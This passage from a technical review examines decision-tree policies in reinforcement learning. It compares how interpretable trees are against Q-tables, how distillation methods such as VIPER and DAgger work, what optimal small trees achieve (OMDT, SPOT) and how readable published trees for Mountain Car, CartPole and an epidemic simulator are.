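
Among axis-aligned trees that perform well, the size has since come down. Costa (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Evolutionary Decision Trees*, reported the first solution to Mountain Car with only seven nodes, about half the size of the previous best. Seven nodes means three splits, so an axis-aligned tree of this size would have an M of 53.4. (Custode and Iacca had already solved the task with one oblique split, so the record presumably doesn't count oblique trees.)

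### How large a tree would lose to the table

Since each axis-aligned split adds 17.8 points, it is easy to calculate when a tree would score worse than the table:

21 × 17.8 = 373.8

22 × 17.8 = 391.6

The table's M is 381.5, so a tree with 21 splits would score slightly better and one with 22 would score worse. A tree with 22 splits isn't large. One with five splits on every path from the root would have 31 splits in total and an M of 551.8. The trees that Pyeatt's method grew on the RobotNav task had about 97 splits, which would give an M of over 1,700.

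The advantage in M therefore comes from the size of these particular trees. Grouping makes a small tree possible, since seven leaves replace the at least several dozen cells that any usable grid would need. But under the same formula, a tree can group states and still be harder to interpret than this table.

The break-even point also depends on the table's size, which is the hardest part of the comparison to check. Neither the preprint nor Custode's thesis reports how many intervals the table used for position and speed, or how its M was calculated. OpenAI's page doesn't give the grid either.

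The score of 381.5 limits how large the table can be. If each stored Q-value counts as one constant, it adds 0.2 points, so the table can have at most 1,908 values, or 636 states with three actions each. The largest square grid that would fit is 25 by 25. The count must also include some operations, perhaps the ones that find the right cell and compare its values, because reaching 381.5 with constants alone would take 1,908.5 of them.

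The table's M depends heavily on how we write the table down. Suppose a 20 by 20 grid stores only the best action in each cell. Its 400 actions add 80 points. Finding the right cell takes two subtractions, two divisions, two roundings and a lookup, which add another 25 to 30. The total is between 105 and 110, almost the same as the best tree's 106.8. If we write the same grid as a tree with a leaf for every cell, it needs 399 splits and its M rises to about 7,100.

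The first version is arguably the fairer comparison, because the trees' scores count one action per leaf and no Q-values. Much of the gap between 381.5 and 106.8 could therefore come from the two extra numbers in each cell, which readers can ignore if they only want to know the policy.

However, M may favor tables too much in another way, because it counts one split as heavily as 89 stored numbers. Most people would surely find a single test easier to read than 89 numbers, unless the numbers formed an obvious pattern. M also gives the same score to a table with clean bands of the same action and one with the salt-and-pepper pattern that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in their pricing agents, since both contain the same number of constants.

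### One table and two variables

Custode and Iacca themselves disagree with M about some of the policies. The mathematical formula in their comparison has an M of 54.7, about half that of their best axis-aligned tree. It tells the car to accelerate to the right if its speed v is between a and b, and to the left otherwise, where x is the position and

a = min( −0.09(x + 0.25)² + 0.03, 0.3(x + 0.9)⁴ − 0.008 )

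b = −0.07(x + 0.38)² + 0.07

They write that this "may be a bit harder to interpret" than their tree. They suggest that M was made for formulas, whereas they want to interpret boundaries between regions, where the number of nonlinear operations may matter more. Similarly, they judge that the tree with nonlinear splits seems harder to read than theirs, despite its M of 66.8, because its boundaries are curved.

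Both judgements are reasonable, but they weaken the argument about the table. If a policy with half the M can be harder to understand, then a table with 3.6 times the M might not be much harder to understand, or harder at all. M is more convincing when the differences are larger. The neural networks in the Mountain Car comparison score between about 31,000 and 984,000, and Custode and Iacca expect that gap to remain under a better measure. They acknowledge that M doesn't suit their purpose perfectly and call for measures designed for machine learning models.

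These judgements are also theirs alone. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024), a review that Iacca co-wrote, describes interpretability as subjective and dependent on a user's knowledge and experience. An engineer used to plots of position against speed might prefer a map of the table, while a programmer might prefer the tree.

The table was also a weak baseline. It came from a leaderboard that anyone can edit, where Mountain Car entrants compete to solve the task in the fewest episodes and gain nothing from a small or readable table. A coarser grid might also have solved the task, and removing the cells that the car never visits could have made the table smaller. A fairer test would train tables with several grid sizes and simplify them as thoroughly as the trees.

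Mountain Car also can't test the claim that a tree keeps only the variables that matter. The task has just two variables, position and speed, and the best axis-aligned tree uses both. The tree does drop most of the grid's thresholds, and none of its leaves selects coasting. Testing the claim requires a task where some variables are irrelevant.

Mountain Car does favour the table in one respect, though, because a table with only two variables is small and easy to draw. The billion-entry table for Lunar Lander would have an M of over 200 million, while the best tree for that task has an M of 118.9. No plausible change to the weights would close that gap. But nobody would train such a table, so the realistic alternative to a tree in a task of this size is a neural network.

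## Turning a finished policy into a tree, and what a size limit costs

When a task is too large for a table, an agent can learn with a neural network, and a second program can then fit a tree to the finished policy. Researchers call this distillation, and it also works for policies learned with a table. The tree isn't used during learning, so it can safely merge any states that share an action, even s1 and s2 in the task that starts in s0.

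Distilling a policy faithfully can produce a tree that is too large to read, because the agent learned the policy without any limit on complexity.

### Copying a table exactly

dtControl, a program that Ashok and colleagues published in 2020, takes a finished controller and builds a tree that chooses the same action in every state. The tree therefore earns exactly the same return.

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) computed the best policy for each of 13 small tasks by planning, then used dtControl to turn each policy into a tree. In one task, a robot crosses a cube of 5 by 5 by 5 cells, and each cell has its own chance of making the robot disappear. A table of the best policy has 125 entries, one action per cell. dtControl's exact tree is barely simpler, with 68 splits and 69 leaves, so a leaf covers fewer than two cells on average.

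Yet Vos and Verwer also found a tree with only seven splits that does equally well. A tree can match the best return without copying the best policy, because it only has to act well in the cells the robot enters. An exact copy has to match the policy in every cell, even where the policy's choice is arbitrary. If two actions are equally good, the planner still picks one, and the copy needs extra splits wherever the pick changes.

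Mountain Car shows the same effect. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees to a neural network with an average return of −101. The trees grew to as many as 340 leaves, and a tree copied from the network this way averaged −102. Custode and Iacca's best axis-aligned tree has seven leaves and averaged −101.72. Nearly all the leaves in the large copy must therefore record details of the network's behaviour that don't affect the return.

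### Copying the decisions that matter

Making the tree smaller means accepting some mistakes and trying to make them harmless. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the states that the original policy (the teacher) visits and the actions it takes there, then fits a tree to these examples. But the tree's mistakes can lead to states that the teacher never visited, for which the tree had no examples.

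A method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", deals with this as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the program records its states and actions.
2. The program fits a tree to the examples.
3. The tree performs the task. For each state it reaches, the program records the action that the teacher would have taken there.
4. The program adds these examples to the old ones, fits a new tree and repeats the process.

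In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 copies of neural networks in several simple forms, including trees. On control and robotics tasks, copies made with DAgger scored higher than those made with behaviour cloning.

DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which gives each example a weight:

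w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, ·)

Here V(s) is the value of state s under the teacher's policy, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is therefore how much return the worst action loses. In the corridor it is 1 in the two end cells and 2 everywhere else, so weighting would change little. But on the grid with the cliff, stepping over the edge lowers the return by about 100, and a wasted step elsewhere lowers it by about 2. One state beside the cliff counts as much as 50 states away from it, so the fitting algorithm will favor splits that get that state right.

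The weight is crude because it depends on the worst action, which the tree may never choose. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −50, the state has a weight of 60, even if the tree's only error is to choose the second action instead of the first, which loses 0.1.

VIPER became the standard point of comparison for later methods, but the evidence that its weights help is mixed. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trees of the same size performed about equally well with and without the weights. This contradicted an earlier result on the video game Pong, though the trees and the version of the game differed. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) also saw little difference for small trees. In their 2025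 experiments, Kohler and colleagues found that the weighted version did better on Atari games, but they ran each version only five times per game.

### Pruning a large copy

Another way to get a small tree is to make a large copy and then cut it down. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves at first and compared several ways of removing them. Their own method usually worked best:

1. It runs the tree and counts the visits to each node.
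2. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes and measures the return.
3. If the return is still high enough, it keeps the change. Otherwise it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has found the nodes that the tree can't do without.
4. It merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, counts the visits again and starts another round.

Checking the return protects branches that the agent rarely visits but needs, which Custode and Iacca's clean-up can delete. The method limits how much return can be lost in each round and in total. For example, suppose the original tree's return is 200, and a user allows a loss of 10 per round and 40 overall. If the current tree's return is 175, the next tree's must be at least 165, and no tree's return may fall below 160.

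For CartPole, the last step of this process reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its return. The results for a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions were less orderly. The original network averaged 262 there, and the usual threshold for solving the task is 200:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
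| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116. Some of the difference could be noise, since returns vary a lot between episodes, but pruning can also remove a branch that was lowering the return. Someone who stopped at 116 leaves would have concluded that a small tree loses nearly half the network's return. But a poor score may only mean that the method hasn't found a good tree of that size.

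### Why a diagonal boundary needs many splits

Some policies need many axis-aligned splits. Suppose a robot moves on a 10 by 10 grid with coordinates x and y, and the best action is up if x is greater than y and right otherwise. A table of this policy has 100 entries. An oblique tree needs only one split, which tests whether x − y is above 0.

An axis-aligned tree can only approximate a diagonal with a staircase. It can use nine splits to separate the ten columns, then one more in each column except the first, where the robot always goes right, to find the boundary. That makes 18 splits and 19 leaves.

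No axis-aligned tree can represent this policy with fewer leaves. Each leaf covers a rectangle, and any rectangle that contains both (3, 3) and (5, 5) also contains (5, 3), where the robot should go up. The same problem arises for any two cells on the diagonal, so the ten diagonal cells need ten leaves. By the same argument, the nine cells just below the diagonal need nine more.

Under the complexity formula that Custode and Iacca use, these 18 splits score 320.4, not far below the 381.5 of their SARSA table. One oblique split on two variables scores 23.4. The tree compresses the policy better on a finer grid, because the number of leaves grows with the length of the diagonal while the number of cells grows with the area. A 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 cells and needs only 199 leaves, though a tree with that many leaves is not readable.

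A small tree can still give the correct action in most cells: 75 of the 100 with one axis-aligned split, at x = 5, and as many as 88 with three splits. Whether the other 12 cells matter depends on how often the robot visits them and how serious a mistake there would be. The small tree may be good enough if a wrong move only delays the robot by a step or two, but not if those cells lie next to a cliff.

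Diagonal boundaries are common in games, where the correct move often depends on whether one object is to the left or right of another. INTERPRETER, a distillation method from Kohler and colleagues (2024), therefore lets each split test either one variable or the difference between two. In Pong, a split can compare the paddle's height with the ball's. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's trees matched the neural networks on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. Axis-aligned trees didn't get near the networks' scores, even with many nodes.

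The extra tests make the search much larger. The game Seaquest has 172 variables, which make 14,706 possible pairs, and the program ran out of memory on games of this size. The search became practical only after the researchers removed variables that never change, which left 54 variables and 1,431 pairs for Seaquest.

### The best possible small tree

To measure how much a size limit lowers the return, we need to know the return of the best tree within that limit. Vos and Verwer built a program, OMDT, that can find this tree and prove that no better one exists within the limit.

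The program treats the whole problem as one large set of equations. Let x(s, a) be how often the agent takes action a in state s during an episode, with later steps discounted. If R(s, a) is the expected reward, the return is

Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

These frequencies can't take arbitrary values, because an agent can only leave a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. If p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, then for every state

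Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The first sum is over actions, and the second is over all previous states and actions. A corridor robot that starts in cell 4 goes right once in each of cells 4, 5 and 6. The frequencies of those three moves are 1, all the others are 0, and the return is −3.

OMDT then adds constraints that define the tree. Each inner node must have exactly one test and each leaf exactly one action, and x(s, a) must be 0 unless a is the action in the leaf that s reaches. A general-purpose solver searches for the tree with the highest return and tracks how much better any remaining tree could be. When that gap reaches zero, the solver has proved that its best tree is optimal. In states that the agent never reaches, every x(s, a) is 0, so giving those states their own leaf would not raise the return.

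Vos and Verwer gave the program two hours for each run. The table below combines their results for OMDT and VIPER. A score of 0 is the return of an agent that acts at random, and 1 is the return of the best policy of any size. Where OMDT didn't finish its proof, the table gives the higher of the two methods' scores, marked ≥ because a better tree may exist.

| Task | States | 4 leaves | 8 leaves | 16 leaves |
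|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a cube | 125 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 64 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.34 | ≥ 0.68 | ≥ 0.81 |
| Ordering stock | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.89 | ≥ 0.92 | ≥ 0.92 |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | ≥ 0.55 | ≥ 0.59 | ≥ 0.72 |
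| Tree-shaped computer network | 128 | 0.37 | ≥ 0.71 | ≥ 0.86 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | ≥ 0.61 | ≥ 0.80 | ≥ 0.83 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | ≥ 0.19 | ≥ 0.50 | ≥ 0.64 |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| XOR | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vos and Verwer conclude that small tasks involve no trade-off between performance and interpretability, since trees with eight leaves perform nearly as well as the best policy in eight of the 13 tasks. In the seven tasks where OMDT proved its eight-leaf tree optimal for that size, the limit lowers performance by at most 5% of the gap between a random policy and the best one.

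However, those seven tasks are probably the easiest ones for small trees, because the solver tends to finish sooner when a tree's return is close to the maximum. The results are worse for four leaves, where ten of the 13 scores are proved. No tree with four leaves can score more than 0.06 in the cube, while eight leaves are enough for a perfect score. A limit of four leaves also loses about two thirds of the possible gain on the largest frozen lake and in the tree-shaped computer network. So the loss can depend sharply on the limit, and there is no reason to think that eight leaves is the right limit for other tasks.

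The scores marked ≥ don't show how much the size limit lowers performance. In noughts and crosses, OMDT's tree scored 0.43 with eight leaves and 0.61 with four, although a larger tree can always do at least as well as a smaller one. The larger tree did worse because OMDT ran out of time on this task, which needs more than 60,000 variables and 200,000 constraints.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a program meant to make the search faster. The program calculates the value of every state under the current tree, holds those values fixed while it searches for a better tree, and then repeats both steps. While the values are fixed, the action in one state doesn't affect the calculation for another, so the program can handle the states in parallel.

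SPOT and OMDT each had an hour on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states, again with at most eight leaves. The version of SPOT that started from a rough OMDT solution did better than OMDT on five tasks, equally well on one and worse on three. These results contradict the paper's claim that this version "consistently outperforms" OMDT. One reported gain of 506% is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, on a scale where the best scores are close to 1. But on the firewire task, SPOT raised the score from 0.05 to 0.64, so most of OMDT's shortfall there came from its search, not the size of the tree.

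SPOT is guaranteed to find the best policy only if a tree within the size limit can express it, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases where the limit forces a worse policy.

Both programs also require all the rewards and transition probabilities in advance. Anyone with that information could compute the best table by planning, so these programs are more useful for measuring how much a size limit worsens a policy than for learning an unfamiliar task.

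### Where copying wastes leaves

Vos and Verwer used the same tasks to test how much VIPER loses by copying a teacher. In the largest frozen lake task, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, on ice that often makes it slide sideways. VIPER's tree scored 0.19 with either eight or 16 leaves, while OMDT's scored 0.68 with eight and 0.81 with 16.

The teacher on this lake often crosses the right-hand side of the grid, and VIPER used several leaves to copy its moves there. But the small tree hardly ever reached that side, and it didn't have enough leaves to avoid the holes on the left. Distillation trains a tree to copy what the teacher would do in each state, but a small tree may need a different, simpler plan.

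Vos and Verwer call this an inherent problem of imitation, but their later results suggest that it depends on the teacher. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the teacher was a neural network trained by Q-learning, not the best possible policy. On the same lake, the network earned 0.64 and VIPER's tree with 16 leaves earned 0.62. (These are raw returns, so they aren't comparable with the scores of 0.19 and 0.68.) The tree did almost as well as the network, perhaps because the network had learned a simpler policy than the best possible one.

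VIPER also shares a weakness with ordinary tree-fitting programs. It chooses one split at a time, so it can miss variables that matter only in combination. The right action in the XOR task depends on two such variables, as with the two-switch lever that the G algorithm failed on. A four-leaf tree can be perfect on this task, but VIPER's four-leaf tree scored 0.13, and even its 16-leaf tree scored only 0.90.

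### Training a small tree directly

If the task's probabilities are unknown, an agent can still train a small tree by trial and error. The 2024 paper by Vos and Verwer presents a method called DTPO, which works like this:

1. The tree starts as a single leaf that chooses every action with equal probability.
2. The agent follows the tree for 10,000 steps. For each state it visits, it calculates new action probabilities, which are higher for actions that turned out better than expected.
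3. It fits a completely new tree to these probabilities and keeps it if it improves the training objective.
4. Every ten rounds, it tests a copy of the tree that always takes the most probable action in each leaf. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best copy.

Each round can replace the first split, so an early mistake doesn't have to be permanent. A neural network helps estimate which actions were better than expected, but the finished policy doesn't use it.

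Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves. They also trained two kinds of neural network, DQN, which uses Q-learning and served as VIPER's teacher, and PPO, which adjusts its policy directly. These are the average returns for six of the tasks:

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
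| CartPole, starting with the pole down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Robot in a cube (easier version) | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Neither way of building a tree is always better. VIPER can't make a good tree from a bad teacher, and in the cube the DQN it copied never learned a useful policy. DTPO did better there, but it failed on the large frozen lake, where the agent rarely reaches the goal by chance and so has little to learn from. In noughts and crosses the teacher was excellent, but its copy was much worse than a tree trained directly, so the loss came from the copying itself.

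The paper reports that a tree beat both networks in four of the 17 tasks. The margins were tiny, and the networks sometimes performed poorly. For example, a DQN averaged 306 on CartPole, far below the maximum of 500, which trees with two splits can reach.

Silva and colleagues proposed another method in 2020, which trains a "soft" tree and makes it "hard" afterwards. In a soft tree, each split tests a weighted sum of all the variables and sends a state partly to both sides, so the chosen action is a blend of all the leaves. Small changes to the weights then have small effects, which makes it easy to train the tree like a neural network. To turn it into an ordinary, hard tree, the program keeps one variable per split and sends each state entirely to one side.

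Converting a soft tree to a hard one can change the action. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and for some state a split gives the left leaf a weight of 0.6 and the right leaf 0.4. The probability of A is 0.55 in the left leaf and 0.1 in the right. The soft tree then gives A a probability of 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37, so B is more likely. The hard tree uses only the left leaf, so it chooses A.

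Marton and colleagues measured how much this costs. They compared it with ordinary distillation and with SYMPOL, their own method, which uses hard splits throughout training:

| Task | Network | Copy of network, depth 8 | Soft tree | Same tree made hard | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −75 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −150 | −124 | −221 | −57 |
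| Mountain Car, continuous | 95 | 96 | −4 | −10 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

Converting the soft tree to a hard one ruined a perfect policy on CartPole and did similar damage on Pendulum. Marton and colleagues ran this competing method themselves, so better settings might have given better results. But Vos and Verwer also tried Silva's method in 2023 and left it out of their comparison because it did no better than acting at random.

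After pruning, SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, counting both inner nodes and leaves. The distilled trees of depth 8 had about 292 and did worse on Lunar Lander and Pendulum. Some of the loss from distillation is therefore avoidable, but SYMPOL still failed on Lunar Lander, where it scored −57.

SYMPOL did best in grid worlds where each split tests whether a certain object is in a certain place. In one, where a robot has to get past a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the neural network scored 0.760. These tests don't produce diagonal boundaries, so axis-aligned splits fit the task well.

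### Making the tree part of the task

A small tree is hard to optimise because changing one split changes which states the agent visits afterwards. This changes both the examples used to fit the tree and which other splits matter. *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, by Topin, Milani and colleagues, treats building the tree as a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent learns which splits to make as well as which actions to take.

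In the corridor, the agent would see only a lower and an upper bound on its cell number, starting at 1 and 10, instead of the number itself. Besides moving left or right, the agent can ask a question such as "is the cell number below 7?", for a small penalty. If the answer is yes, the bounds become 1 and 6. The agent then moves right, and the bounds return to 1 and 10.

The agent's choices depend only on the bounds, so anyone can read its policy as a tree. The question it asks at the starting bounds is the first split, and each pair of bounds at which it moves is a leaf. Even if a neural network makes these choices during training, the finished tree reproduces them exactly. The penalty for questions encourages short trees.

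The ordinary Q-learning update fails here because the bounds return to 1 and 10 after every move. The agent then sees the same thing wherever it has ended up, so the value it assigns to the next state is the same whether the move was good or bad. This is the s0 problem again, with every state merged into one. Topin and colleagues solve it with a second set of Q-values that depends on the true state. The agent uses these values to judge moves during training but not to choose them.

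They tested the method on a production task in which an agent has to make items in the right order. Their trees had an average depth of about 4, compared with about 6 for VIPER, and earned almost the same return. The difference in depth grew as they added more items. When several policies are equally good, the penalty leads the agent to one that needs few questions, while VIPER copies whichever one the teacher learned.

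Marton and colleagues later objected that the new task is harder than the original one, which limits the method to very simple problems. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) explains part of the difficulty. The agent can't see the full state, and a tree can be extracted only if its policy depends on the current bounds alone and always chooses the same action for the same bounds.

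Such restrictions can leave an agent with no good policy to learn. In the two-room task, the agent earns 1 each time it changes rooms. If its tree has no questions, its best policy is to choose between the rooms with equal probability, which earns 0.5 per step on average. Always choosing the same room earns at most one reward, because the agent then stays there. Methods that gradually adjust probabilities can therefore settle on random choice, although an agent whose tree checks the current room would earn 1 at every step.

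### When a small tree is enough

Small trees can work even when the table is large. In the stock-ordering task above, a shop has 101 possible stock levels and 100 possible orders, so its Q-table has 10,100 entries. A tree with two leaves scores 0.99. It allows only two order sizes, but an order slightly too large or too small presumably costs the shop very little.

Vos and Verwer also looked for the smallest trees that came close to the best return in four other tasks, using the best of six runs. CartPole needed 4 leaves, the 4 by 4 frozen lake 8 and Pendulum 16. The fourth task, a version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down, needed far more; the paper gives 64 leaves in one place and at least 128 in another. The state variables are almost the same as in ordinary CartPole, but the agent has to swing the pole up before balancing it, and each stage needs its own rules.

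Precise control of several joints is harder still. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, Ringer and Tokic's copies with up to 1,024 leaves scored 1,815, compared with 3,917 for the network. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, they scored 5,023, compared with 8,898. A leaf that always applies the same forces can't adjust them smoothly as the robot moves, which is probably why so many leaves were not enough. INTERPRETER's trees also failed on Walker2d, but they matched their teacher on HalfCheetah with at most 64 nodes, so the result depends on the teacher too.

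The type of split can matter as much as the number of leaves. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL's axis-aligned trees averaged −57, compared with 246 for Custode and Iacca's oblique trees. The splits may not explain the whole difference, because the two teams used different training methods and amounts of training. However, Custode and Iacca had no success with axis-aligned trees on Lunar Lander either.

In the 2025 experiments by Kohler and colleagues, no type of policy gave the best balance of return and simplicity in every task. They measured simplicity by the size of the policy and the time it takes to choose an action. A small neural network gave the best balance on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong. None of the simplified policies solved Seaquest, which had 180 state variables in the version they used. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

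But a task with a single variable can also need a deep tree to solve well. Topin and colleagues designed one in which an agent drives along a three-lane road 50 units long. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit. The other two have about 33 potholes in total, at irregular intervals, and each one reduces the reward by 5. Always staying in the first lane needs no splits and scores 45. Their best trees scored 49.2 but were almost ten levels deep, because the agent has to change lanes repeatedly at particular points. This policy is easier to read as a table. If we divided the road into 100 cells and coloured each one by lane, a reader could see the whole route in one strip.

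## What can be read from a tree, and whether it keeps the right variables

A reader can turn a small tree into rules by following each path to its action. These rules describe the policy exactly, but people usually also want to know which variables matter in the task and why an action works. Custode and Iacca published and explained their best trees for Mountain Car, CartPole and Lunar Lander.

### Two trees turned into rules

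Their best axis-aligned tree for Mountain Car has seven leaves, but only two of them accelerate the car to the left. If x is the position and v the speed, this happens when

v < 0 and x > −0.9

or when

0 ≤ v < 0.035 and −0.4 ≤ x ≤ −0.3

Everywhere else, the car accelerates to the right. The bottom of the valley is at about −0.52 and the finish is at 0.5. Under the first condition, a car that is rolling left keeps accelerating left, further up the left-hand hill, until it starts to brake at −0.9. The second condition applies when the car is just to the right of the bottom and moving right too slowly to reach the top. The car then turns back early to get a longer run-up.

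One of the trees that Custode and Iacca evolved without Q-learning has a single split and averages −119.34. It presumably tests only whether the speed is below zero, and so always pushes the car the way it is already moving. The six-split tree averages −101.72, so braking and turning back early seem to save about 18 steps. A reader can learn from this that the car needs to build up speed but doesn't need to climb as high as it can on every swing.

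The reason for the threshold at −0.9 is less clear. Custode and Iacca relate it to the left-hand border at −1.2, but the car may also brake there because going further would waste time. The tree fits both explanations.

The two-split CartPole tree moves the cart right to catch the pole if the pole's angle θ is at least 0.022 (about 1.3 degrees to the right) or its angular speed ω is at least 0.074. In one odd case, the pole leans slightly right and is slowly falling right, but the cart moves left. Custode and Iacca explain that this is harmless because the pole soon speeds up enough to cross a threshold, and the cart then moves right.

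The thresholds are partly arbitrary. CartPole is symmetric between left and right, but this tree isn't. If the pole leans right and is swinging back to the left (θ = 0.1, ω = −0.5), the tree moves the cart right. A symmetric tree would move it left in the mirror-image state (θ = −0.1, ω = 0.5), but this one moves it right again. A mirror-image tree, which moves right if ω is above −0.074 and θ is above −0.022, would do equally well on average, so the task doesn't determine the exact boundary.

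Another method found nearly the mirror image of this policy. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, evolved ordered lists of if-then rules, which work like a tree with one long branch. Their CartPole policy, which also scored 500, moves right if θ is above −0.02 and ω is above −0.30, and left otherwise. People can misread even a rule with two tests. *BASIL* describes this one as applying when the angular speed is positive, but a threshold of −0.30 also includes some poles that are turning left.

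The oblique CartPole tree is harder to read, partly because one of its weights seems to have the wrong sign. The further right the cart is, the more the rule favours pushing it right. This makes sense only if we think one step ahead, because pushing the cart right tips the pole left, and the cart then has to move left to catch it. Custode and Iacca used a page of algebra to reduce the rule to "move right if θ > −½(v + ω)", where v is the cart's speed, and they interpret this as a prediction of where the pole is about to lean. The simplified rule leaves out the cart's position.

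### Lessons from larger tasks

An oblique tree doesn't automatically drop variables. In the Lunar Lander tree, each of the four splits has a weight for each of the eight variables, so a reader has to decide which terms are small enough to ignore. Custode and Iacca decided by comparing the typical size of each term. They found, for example, that the lander tolerates a tilt of about 0.15 radians at its starting height but almost none near the ground.

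The researchers had expected the main engine to depend on the lander's height or vertical speed. But after they dropped the small terms from one of the two splits that control the engine, that split compared only angular speed with horizontal speed. They report that experiments supported dropping these terms, but they give no scores for the simplified rules.

Custode's thesis applies the method to restrictions during an epidemic. The simulator models a town of 1,000 people with ten hospital places. The agent receives 12 variables and chooses one of five levels of restrictions, from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (heavy social distancing, with offices and shops closed). It loses reward for strict restrictions and for having more critical patients than hospital places. The best tree has two splits:

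| Share of people never infected | Any known infections so far? | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | No | Stage 0 |
| Above 90% | Yes | Stage 3 |
| 90% or less | Not tested | Stage 2 |

Custode interprets this as a strong response to the first wave, followed by slightly looser restrictions that prevent new waves. The tree earned more reward than eight hand-written policies and than approximations of the Italian and Swedish governments' policies. All these tests used the same simulator. Custode warns that a different epidemic, or a town with more infections at the start, could produce a very different tree.

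Both variables count infections since the start, so apart from measurement errors they can only change in one direction. Under these rules, the town goes from stage 0 to stage 3 and perhaps to stage 2, but it never lifts the restrictions. Custode doesn't discuss this, and the published graphs cover about 120 days, which may be too short for it to matter much. But a policymaker would want to know when the restrictions should end.

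The tree also doesn't test how many patients are critical or whether the hospital is full, although the reward depends on hospital places. Hospitals still matter to the task, but the policy may keep infections low enough that checking the hospital rarely changes the decision.

In their supply-chain work, Genetti and colleagues trained trees to decide which of 100 orders a fictional company should outsource. Each order needs between 0 and 20 units of each of three components, A, B and C. Two tree-building methods produced the same rule, which was to outsource any order that needs more than four units of A.

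Because the quantities are uniformly random, the rule outsources about 76% of orders. An order earns 100 if it is on time, and outsourcing it costs 30, so the company would earn about 10,000 − 76 × 30 = 7,720 if all 100 orders were on time. Genetti and colleagues' trees averaged between 7,663 and 7,713 on the three lists of orders they tried. The rule may work mainly because it leaves the company's own plants with a manageable number of orders. A threshold on B or C would do that too, so the rule's success doesn't show that A is the bottleneck. The two methods' agreement is some evidence that A is special, but training a tree without A would be a better test.

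Genetti and colleagues also trained trees to schedule the production of laser-cutting machines. On one artificial list of orders, the best tree gave priority to the machine type that is quickest to build. But the trees' schedules for this list took slightly longer than the best ones found by random search, so this priority may not be very useful. On 345 real orders, the first split tested the delivery date. The trees' schedules took 15% longer on average than those from a rule that puts the earliest due date first. The delivery date was a useful variable, but the company could have used it without a tree. They left a comparison with the company's own scheduling practice to future work.

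### A controller with two of ten variables

*Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar, Deb and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger simplification, for a simulated robot arm with five links and a motor only at the last joint. The arm has to lift its tip to a given height. The state has ten variables, an angle and an angular speed for each joint.

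They first trained a neural network with 5,699 parameters and copied it into a tree with four nonlinear splits. Next they adjusted the numbers in the splits to increase the return over whole episodes. Finally they ran the tree for 10,000 steps and removed the parts that the arm never used. Only one split was left. The motor turns one way if

ω₅ ≤ ∛(1.885 − 0.115 / θ₂³)

and the other way if not. Here ω₅ is the angular speed of the last joint and θ₂ is the angle of the second link, both rescaled so that their values in the training data run from 1 to 2. The arm reached the target height in 99% of episodes, compared with 89% for the network.

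The motor's direction depends almost entirely on ω₅, the speed of the last joint, at least within the range of the training data. The policy also uses θ₂, but as θ₂ goes from 1 to 2, the threshold for ω₅ only rises from 1.210 to 1.232. Dhebar and colleagues don't report what happens if θ₂ is held constant, which would be easy to test.

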